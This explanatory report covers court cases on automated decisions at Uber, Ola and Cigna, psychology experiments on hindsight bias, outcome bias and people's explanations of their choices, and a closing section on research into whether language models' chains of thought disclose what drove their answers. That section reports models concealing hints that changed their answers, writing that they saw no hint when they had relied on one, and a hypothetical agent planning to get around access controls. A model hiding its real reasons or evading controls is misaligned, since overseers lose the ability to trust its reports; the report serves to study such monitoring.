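In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had accused drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which cost the drivers a significant part of their income. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) records that there was no personal contact with the drivers. Uber maintained that the decisions were not solely automated because its staff had reviewed the software's findings.

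The lower court had accepted Uber's argument, but the Court of Appeal rejected it. According to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, the appeal court found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The drivers were therefore entitled to information about how the software had produced its findings. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold what the drivers needed to understand the decisions.

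The lower court had already found in 2021 that Ola used automated decision-making. The drivers' lawyer told UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that he knew of no earlier court finding of this kind about workers. International Employment Lawyer reports that, after the appeal, both companies had to give drivers more information about how automated decisions affected them.

The App Drivers & Couriers Union, which supported the drivers, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber responded to the order mainly with more information about its human reviews, and that it again argued the dismissals had not been automated. The judge found that Uber had explained nothing about the automated part of the decision.

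An automated output can control a result even when the human review was real. A careful reviewer might read a driver's whole file and accept a fraud finding that she would never have reached on her own, in which case the output would still have controlled the deactivation. Control is easier to establish if the review was only symbolic, because no person was judging the driver and the account would presumably have stayed open without the software's finding.

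A company that wants to prove its reviews are real could record the files each reviewer opened, the questions she asked the driver, and the findings she rejected. A low rejection rate would not prove that the reviews were symbolic, since the software might usually be right. To check, the company could give reviewers some files without the software's finding and see how often they reach the same one.

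### Cigna: an inference from seconds per claim

Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, reported that a Cigna algorithm checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

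Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, which suggests that the doctors were not judging individual claims. An average could include a few careful reviews among thousands of instant ones, but the workload supports the same inference. An internal scorecard credited one doctor with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. If she had worked 40 hours a week and done nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each. This calculation depends on the scorecard, but not on how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds. Former Cigna doctors said that the scorecard's figures were total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

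Short review times can rule out a careful reading, but long ones would not prove that a doctor had read the file, because she might have just left it open. Review times also cannot show that a denial was wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that it identified claims the company had a right to refuse. An outside reviewer overturned one denial, of a $350 vitamin D test, but appeals are a poor measure of the error rate because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

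ProPublica describes a presentation that gives better evidence that the software controlled payments. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without reviewing the patient's file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead Cigna to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying. The estimate compares what Cigna would do with and without the software's flag, as the causal test requires. However, it was a forecast, and the presentation did not count the denials that followed.

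Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement saying that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", that reviews take place after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim.

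The causal test is the same whether or not PxDx counts as an algorithm, because software that compares two codes with a list produces an automated output, however simple the comparison.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its insurance plans required, because they used the PxDx algorithm to deny the claims. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. It held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also thought that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot even oversee the algorithm. The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the 1.2-second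 figure was accurate.

Cigna won part of the ruling because certain records did not exist. One of its medical officers declared that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that there were no such letters for three of the six patients. Those patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence, so the court found that PxDx had not handled their claims and dismissed their complaints about its use. The absence of a letter is good evidence only if Cigna always sends one, and the court had only Cigna's word for that. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that insurers in some other cases have also denied using an algorithm on the patients' claims, and that patients can struggle to prove otherwise.

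In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the 1.2-second allegation and denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

The case has not reached trial, which is set for 30 November 2027. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the patients' lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath, in coordination with a similar case in Connecticut. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to let the patients file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026.

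## Experiments on people's memory, explanations and reasons

The lawyers questioning Cigna's witnesses under oath are asking about claims the company decided years ago. Accident investigators also ask doctors, pilots and drivers about past decisions. Both depend on people remembering what they thought and knowing why they acted, and psychologists have tested these two abilities since the 1970s. Other experiments have tested how people judge a decision afterwards, and whether having to give reasons changes the decision.

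### Knowing how it ended

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments on it. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read no outcome, while four other groups each read that a different outcome had happened.

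In one comparison by Fischhoff, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all of them, students who had read an ending rated it as more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, once the doctor in the gentamicin case knows that her patient's kidneys have failed, she may remember the morning's blood test as standing out more than it did when she signed the order.

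Asking people to ignore the ending made little difference. Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. A third experiment asked 94 students to guess how others who did not know the ending had answered. Knowing the ending raised the guesses by 8.7 points. A reviewer who tries to imagine what a doctor could have foreseen faces the same task.

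Fischhoff also describes a study that compared people's written predictions with their later memories of them. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not. Neither they nor the researchers could have detected these errors without the original answers.

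The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, covered 95 studies and found that the estimates of people who knew the outcome differed from those of people who didn't by 0.39 standard deviations (*d* = 0.39). If the estimates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than one who doesn't about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the knowledge had no effect.

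Even that figure may be too high for accident reviews, because general-knowledge questions produced larger effects than real events or case histories did. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that the effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about it has little effect.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 people and a *d* of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and a *d* of only 0.12 when all comparisons were combined. Both failed studies also looked at depression and describe their main result in almost the same words, so they may not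 be independent. Given the earlier meta-analyses, hindsight bias probably exists, but an investigator can't assume that a particular witness has it.

### Judging identical decisions by their results

A reviewer who judges the odds correctly can still be unfair to a decision-maker. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, when the reviewer knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but killed 8 per cent of patients. The decision scored 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

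Good outcomes raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points across all the matched cases. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they gave higher ratings after good outcomes.

These students might have suspected that the doctor knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore asked 40 other people to rate choices between simple gambles, with odds set by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, winning raised the rating of a choice by about 10 points. Ratings also rose by 5 points when the declined gamble would have lost.

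Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (*d* = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision himself, *d* was 0.77. These effects are larger than the original ones, perhaps because nobody could remember and repeat a rating they had given for the other outcome. The study used only one scenario, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other decisions.

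Unlike in the original study, most participants in the replication said that the outcome *should* count, and only 44 said it should not. Even those 44 gave lower ratings after a failure (*d* = 0.64), but for the majority the effect may reflect a considered view about how to judge decisions as well as a lapse.

That view is sometimes reasonable because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew. A contemporaneous record weakens this justification. If the gentamicin doctor had typed her note about the severe infection at 14:20, a reviewer could assess her reasoning directly and rely less on the kidney failure as evidence.

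Outcomes also affect professionals' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings of "appropriate" care fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

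Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found a similar effect among 62 doctors, mostly general practitioners, who supervise trainees in the Netherlands. In one of six cases, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without testing for a blood clot in the lung. The antibiotics worked in one version of the case, and in the other the patient had a clot and got worse. Across the six cases, the supervisors gave trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where 6 is the Dutch pass mark.

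The trainee had made the same mistake both times, so the supervisors may have been too generous to the lucky trainees rather than too harsh to the unlucky ones. A hospital that reviews decisions only after harm will miss the mistakes that happened to cause none. The written feedback would not have revealed the bias either, because about 97 per cent of the comments were about the trainee's reasoning and actions rather than the result. A review that discusses only the process can still be influenced by the outcome.

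A bad outcome may affect people's ratings of care less when the care was clearly good. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024) tested 191 participants, most of them emergency physicians. They rated care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases, but not in a headache case that the researchers had designed as an example of excellent care.

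All of these reviewers worked from short written cases. A real review panel may have the full file, several meetings and the chance to question the doctor, and these experiments cannot show whether that would reduce the effect. A panel could reduce it by having some members rate the decision from the contemporaneous records before they learn what happened to the patient.

### Reasons people give for their choices

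An explanation can be wrong even when the person giving it doesn't know the outcome. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

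Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation work out a plausible reason from general beliefs, such as that shoppers choose stockings for their knit or sheerness. In a supporting experiment, participants assessed a job applicant and then said how much each detail in her file had affected them. Their answers resembled the guesses of other people who had only been asked how such details might affect someone. If participants had been observing their own thinking, they should have been more accurate than outsiders.

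In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Newell and Shanks dispute the stockings result. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless an earlier one seemed better. Position would then have affected their choice without being their reason for it, and their denials would have been honest and correct. Shoppers also had nothing real to report about the stockings, whereas a doctor choosing a dose has a blood test and a sick patient to consider. The stockings study is better evidence that people miss small influences than that they are always ignorant of their reasons.

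People can explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent counting suspicions they voiced later. Some justified their supposed choice with features that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings.

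The researchers called this *choice blindness*, and it also occurs with opinions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had 160 people rate statements in a questionnaire on moral issues, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. When the participants read their answers back, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many then argued for it.

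Suppose the hospital's log wrongly recorded that the gentamicin doctor chose "will discuss with patient". If an investigator showed her the entry and asked why she chose it, she could give a fluent answer, and the investigator might then treat her testimony as independent confirmation of the log. The investigator could keep the two sources separate by first asking her what she did and then showing her the log. She might be more likely to notice the error than participants who chose between faces, because choosing a dose matters more, but these experiments don't show how much more likely.

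### Thinking aloud and remembering later

Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to, but have to guess when asked about something they never attended to or no longer remember. A person multiplying 36 by 24 in her head can say "carry the two" as she does it, but if someone asks her an hour later why she used that method, she may have to make up an answer.

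Ericsson and Simon preferred reports made during a task, but also accepted reports given straight after a short one, while the thoughts were still in memory. Kuusela and Paul found in *A Comparison of Concurrent and Retrospective Verbal Protocol Analysis* (2000) that people who spoke while deciding reported more of their steps, while people who spoke afterwards said more about their final choice. A late account may therefore omit options that someone considered and dropped.

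Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies to test whether speaking during a task changes how people do it. The nearly 3,500 participants worked either silently or while talking. Simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), though it tended to slow people down. Participants who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who worked silently.

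When a doctor has to type her reason for overriding an alert, explaining the decision may change it. That could be good for the patient, but it also means that a hospital cannot use the recorded reasons to find out how doctors would have decided if they had not been asked. Most of the studies used puzzles and similar tasks, so their results may not hold on a busy ward, where a doctor may resent the delay and type anything to close the window.

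Thinking aloud is also limited because people can report only what they notice. A shopper who doesn't realise that an item's position affects her choice won't mention it while choosing either. The same would apply to a doctor whose judgement shifted because the software displayed its recommended dose in bold.

### Underestimating a chatbot's influence

If people overlook some influences on their choices, they may also misjudge how far an automated output moved them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested this in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*. ChatGPT had given them answers both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. Each of 767 American participants read one of these answers and then judged a dilemma, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley.

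Participants tended to agree with whichever advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet about 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without it. The researchers also asked participants what they would have judged without the advice, and the answers still leaned towards it. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the two groups should have given similar answers if they were right about what they would have thought without it.

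The experiment shows that the groups were wrong on average, but not which participants changed their judgement because of the advice. Calculating a weight of advice requires each participant's first judgement, which nobody recorded. Asking for it afterwards would have made the chatbot's influence look smaller than it was.

Advice can also influence people without their noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their texts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side, and they were often unaware of the assistant's bias.

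Neither experiment used experts making decisions in their own field. After years of training, a radiologist may have firmer opinions about a scan than most people have about runaway trolleys. She may also have learned when to trust a particular program. But her statement that the software made no difference is still weak evidence without a check, such as a reading she saved before the software displayed its result.

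### When people have to justify themselves

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of earlier experiments, Lerner and Tetlock found that the effect of having to justify a decision depends heavily on when people learn they must do so and who the audience is. People think more carefully and self-critically if they know in advance that they must explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares how they decided, not only about the result, and whose views they don't know. If they already know the audience's views, they tend to agree with them. If they learn only after committing themselves that they must justify a decision, they tend to defend it.

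In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock had participants read the evidence in a murder case, with the incriminating facts either first or last. People who did not have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Telling people before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict prevented this, but telling them afterwards did not.

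This gives hospitals a practical reason, separate from accuracy, to ask doctors to explain decisions when they make them. A doctor who knows she will have to explain an override may look at the blood test again before signing, whereas an inquiry two days later can only lead her to defend what she did. However, if she knows managers disapprove of overrides, she may follow a bad recommendation because it is easier to justify.

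*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability reduces *automation bias*, which is over-reliance on automated systems. Students did a simulated flying task with a computer aid that monitored the instruments. The aid sometimes failed to report a problem or gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those who had to justify only their speed, or only their performance on a separate tracking task, showed no such improvement.

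A requirement to give reasons may therefore backfire if managers ask about the wrong thing. A hospital that questions doctors about how quickly they clear their alerts makes them accountable for speed, but probably not for reading the alerts carefully.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 of them in a flight simulator and found that telling them they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did check the automation more often, but this was a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals are used to answering for their work, so a warning from an experimenter may add little.

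The same experiment allowed a direct comparison between pilots' memories and a record of what the simulator had displayed. An automated message reported an engine fire that the other instruments did not confirm, and pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, many remembered seeing other signs of fire, although the simulator had not displayed any. An accident investigator with only their testimony would have concluded that the pilots checked the message against other evidence, when they had probably shut the engine down because of the message alone.

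### Mock jurors and doctors who use AI

Outsiders also judge whether a doctor was right to accept or reject automated advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving advice from an AI, and whose patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, they showed no similar preference for a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose.

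In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) described to 1,334 American adults a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. An AI system had also missed it in some versions and had found it in others. In the brain bleed case, about 50 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73 per cent did when the AI had found it. For lung cancer, the figures were about 64 and 79 per cent.

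The difference between the two versions need not be a bias, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in both. In one version the radiologist had an AI warning at the time, and ignoring a good warning is a worse decision than making the same mistake without one. How much worse depends on how often the system raises false alarms, which jurors can't know from one correct warning. When Bernstein and colleagues added the false-alarm rate to the brain bleed case, fewer participants sided with the patient. A hospital could supply that rate only if it had kept records of the system's other warnings, including the wrong ones.

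This experiment did not vary whether the radiologist had documented her own reading before she saw the AI's. Such a record would show that she had examined the scan independently, and a later change would be evidence that the AI had influenced her. The record might also count against her. If she had written "no bleed" and kept that reading after the AI's warning, jurors could conclude either that she had checked twice or that she had refused to reconsider. A note of why she rejected the warning would help them decide which, provided she wrote it before anyone knew about the bleed.

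Participants in these studies read a short summary alone and gave an opinion online. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of verdicts. The comparisons between versions are more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them, but a trial could make those differences larger or smaller.

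## Experiments on language models' explanations of their own outputs

Suppose an AI agent handles the gentamicin order and lowers the dose after reading the alert. In its chain of thought, the agent writes that the patient's kidneys are weak and a smaller dose is safer. An investigator who accepts this text as the full reason assumes that the agent wrote it before placing the order, that it influenced the order, and that it includes every other influence. A reliable log can prove only the timing.

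An investigator could read the chain of thought the agent wrote while making its decision, or ask the agent for its reasons a week later. Experiments so far suggest that the chain of thought is the better record, but it often omits whatever decided the answer. Researchers can test for such omissions by changing one line of the question or of the model's reasoning and running the model again.

### Inserting a hint

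Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the main test of models' explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models prompts with added features that favoured one answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features shifted the models' answers, but the models' chains of thought did not mention them.

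In a typical version, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer. She then asks it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, she concludes that the hint controlled the answer and checks whether the chain acknowledges it. Researchers call a chain *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer, which is close to what Brandes means by fidelity. The test measures one part of this, the disclosure rate:

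disclosure rate = switches to the hinted answer that the chain acknowledges / all switches to the hinted answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Young reports disclosure rates of 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The models wrote longer chains when they left out the hint than when they disclosed it, so a detailed chain is not necessarily more complete. When further training made a model rely more on hints to earn rewards, it disclosed them less than 2 per cent of the time.

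Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of cases, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more obvious hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

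The disclosure rate also depended heavily on the method of marking. For hints from a professor, the rate was 97.3 per cent with a search for key phrases and a panel of language models for unclear cases. It was 53.9 per cent when a different model judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. A chain of thought can mention the professor without presenting the professor's view as the reason for the answer. No single percentage therefore describes how often language models disclose their reasons.

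How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. By the stricter marking, they acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If hospital agents behave in the same way, their chains will seldom mention the alerts that correctly changed a dose, and an investigator who reads only the chains will underestimate the alerts' influence.

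A hospital also needs to store the agent's chain of thought, not just its reply. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make a model look again at option B and find an argument for it. A chain that set out this argument would correctly describe how the model reached B, but not why it reconsidered B. This is a fair defence of the chain as a description of reasoning, but it is less help to an investigator who wants to know whether an alert controlled a dose, because such a chain would leave out the alert.

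The objection does not apply to chains that make false statements about the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, although their answers depended on one.

### Chains written after the answer is settled

A model's answer can be effectively settled before the model writes its chain of thought. The model processes the whole question before it produces the first word of the chain, and by then its internal activity may already favour one answer. The chain would then be a post hoc rationalisation, even though the log correctly shows that it was written before the answer.

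In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought was post hoc by cutting it short or adding mistakes to it. If the answer stayed the same, they took the chain to be post hoc. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions what this test measures. A model that can solve a problem without a chain will tend to give the same answer whatever happens to the chain, so the test may partly measure how good the model is at the task.

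Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, examined the models' internal activity instead. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four kinds of yes-or-no question. For 500 questions of each kind, they recorded a model's activity just before its chain of thought began, then calculated the average difference between the cases that ended in "yes" and those that ended in "no". They used this difference as a *probe*, a simple tool for reading information from a model's internal activity, and tested it on 500 new questions.

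They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows their results averaged across the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | AUC before the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
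| Judging sports statements | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

On the first two tasks, the chain barely improved accuracy and the probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly. The probe did worst on logical deduction, which Cox and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models work out those answers while writing. This is plausible, but the pattern has exceptions. The chain helped almost as much on sports statements as on logical deduction, yet the probe still did well there. The chain did not improve the smallest Gemma model's accuracy on logical deduction, yet that model's probe was the weakest of all, perhaps because the model was often guessing.

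To test whether this early activity affected the answer, the researchers *steered* the models by adding the probe's "yes" or "no" direction to their activity as they wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case, a steered model accepted a false sports statement and justified it in its chain by claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In another, the model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. A reader could see the contradiction about limes from the chain alone, but would need outside knowledge to catch the false claim about Messi.

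The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced that answer directly instead of changing an earlier commitment. Steering also had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model in the study, and the probe predicted that model's answers less well on three of the four tasks. Companies often build agents on reasoning models, so the main results may not apply to those agents.

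A misleading chain of thought can change even an answer that a model reaches early. When Cox and colleagues removed the chain from the anachronism questions, no model changed more than 14 per cent of its answers, but every model changed more than half when they replaced it with a misleading one.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) combined probes with the hint test. It calls an answer *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, and *aligned* if the model would have chosen that option anyway. An investigator has to make the same distinction when a doctor's order matches an alert that may or may not have changed the doctor's mind. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, algebra, science and common sense, and kept only cases where the chain of thought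 did not mention the hint.

A probe applied before the models had written anything predicted which answers would be motivated, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. In the harder comparison between motivated and aligned answers, this early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the entire chain, and a probe applied at the end of the chain did better. The models' internal activity therefore contained evidence of the hint's influence that GPT-5-nano could not find in the text, although a stronger reader might have found more.

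Mirtaheri and Belkin used another probe to identify which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen on academic questions, the probe was 99 per cent accurate at the start of the chain of thought, close to chance (25 per cent) in the middle, and 95 per cent accurate near the end. This suggests that the model returned to the hint as it approached its answer, without mentioning it.

These probes need access to the model's internals and training on thousands of questions answered with and without hints. An investigator with that much access could instead rerun the agent without the alert. Probes would be more useful for checking decisions as they happen, when there is no time for reruns, but a probe trained on exam questions may not work on hospital orders.

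### When the model needs its chain

How much a model relies on its chain of thought depends on its training. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for an answer before and after the chain, mostly on questions where earlier work had found that chains help little. *Distilled* models, which learn by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model, changed their answer in 65 per cent of cases. Ordinary instruction-following models did so in 25 per cent, and full reasoning models in 24 per cent.

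A model might consider other options in its chain and then return to its original choice, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the chain had no effect. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the model assigned to its final answer after each step of the chain. For ordinary models this probability usually stayed flat, but it changed more on graduate-level science questions.

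They then compared whether a chain influenced the answer with whether it disclosed the hint. Some distilled models' chains led them step by step to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. Some reasoning models' chains acknowledged the hint, but these models already strongly favoured the hinted answer before the chain began, and the chain hardly changed this. Evidence that a chain influenced an action therefore does not show that the chain states every influence, and a chain that discloses the real influence may have had no effect of its own.

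A chain should be most informative when the model cannot do the task without it. If a problem has too many steps for the model to solve before it starts writing, the model has to put intermediate results into the chain, where an investigator can read them. The results for logical deduction and difficult science questions fit this argument, but neither study tested it directly. Even a necessary chain can be incomplete. For example, an agent that has to write out a dose calculation might not mention that an alert prompted it to recalculate.

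Many safety decisions are simple for a model. An agent that reads "kidney function low" beside a table of doses could probably choose the lower dose without a chain of thought, so any chain of thought it wrote would be weak evidence of why it chose that dose. A plan to get around a hospital's access controls would take more steps, and the agent would be more likely to reveal it in its chain of thought.

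An investigator also has to judge a particular chain rather than an average. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The experts judged the chain unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers (23 per cent) and 204 of 393 wrong ones (52 per cent), so a correct answer is only weak evidence of a faithful chain. They classed about 42 per cent of the unfaithful chains as post hoc.

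However, the experts could not observe the models' internal reasoning. They relied on visible signs such as skipped steps, so they would probably have accepted a tidy argument for an answer the model had already chosen. Their labels agreed closely, which shows that they applied their criteria consistently but does not show that the criteria were right.

### Asking the model afterwards

A later explanation is also weaker because a language model does not normally remember its earlier processing as a person might. It can only read the text that remains in the conversation, and some chat systems delete old chains of thought before the next question. The model then has to infer its reasons from its answer, much as an outsider would.

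Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested models' later explanations by planting a reason in the chain of thought. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a line telling the model to leave him out. One version gave a mild reason, that propagandists had misused his name, and another gave an extreme one, hatred of humans. Across 50 such questions, the inserted lines reduced the share of lists with the expected item from over 99 per cent to between 7 and 44 per cent, depending on the model and the reason.

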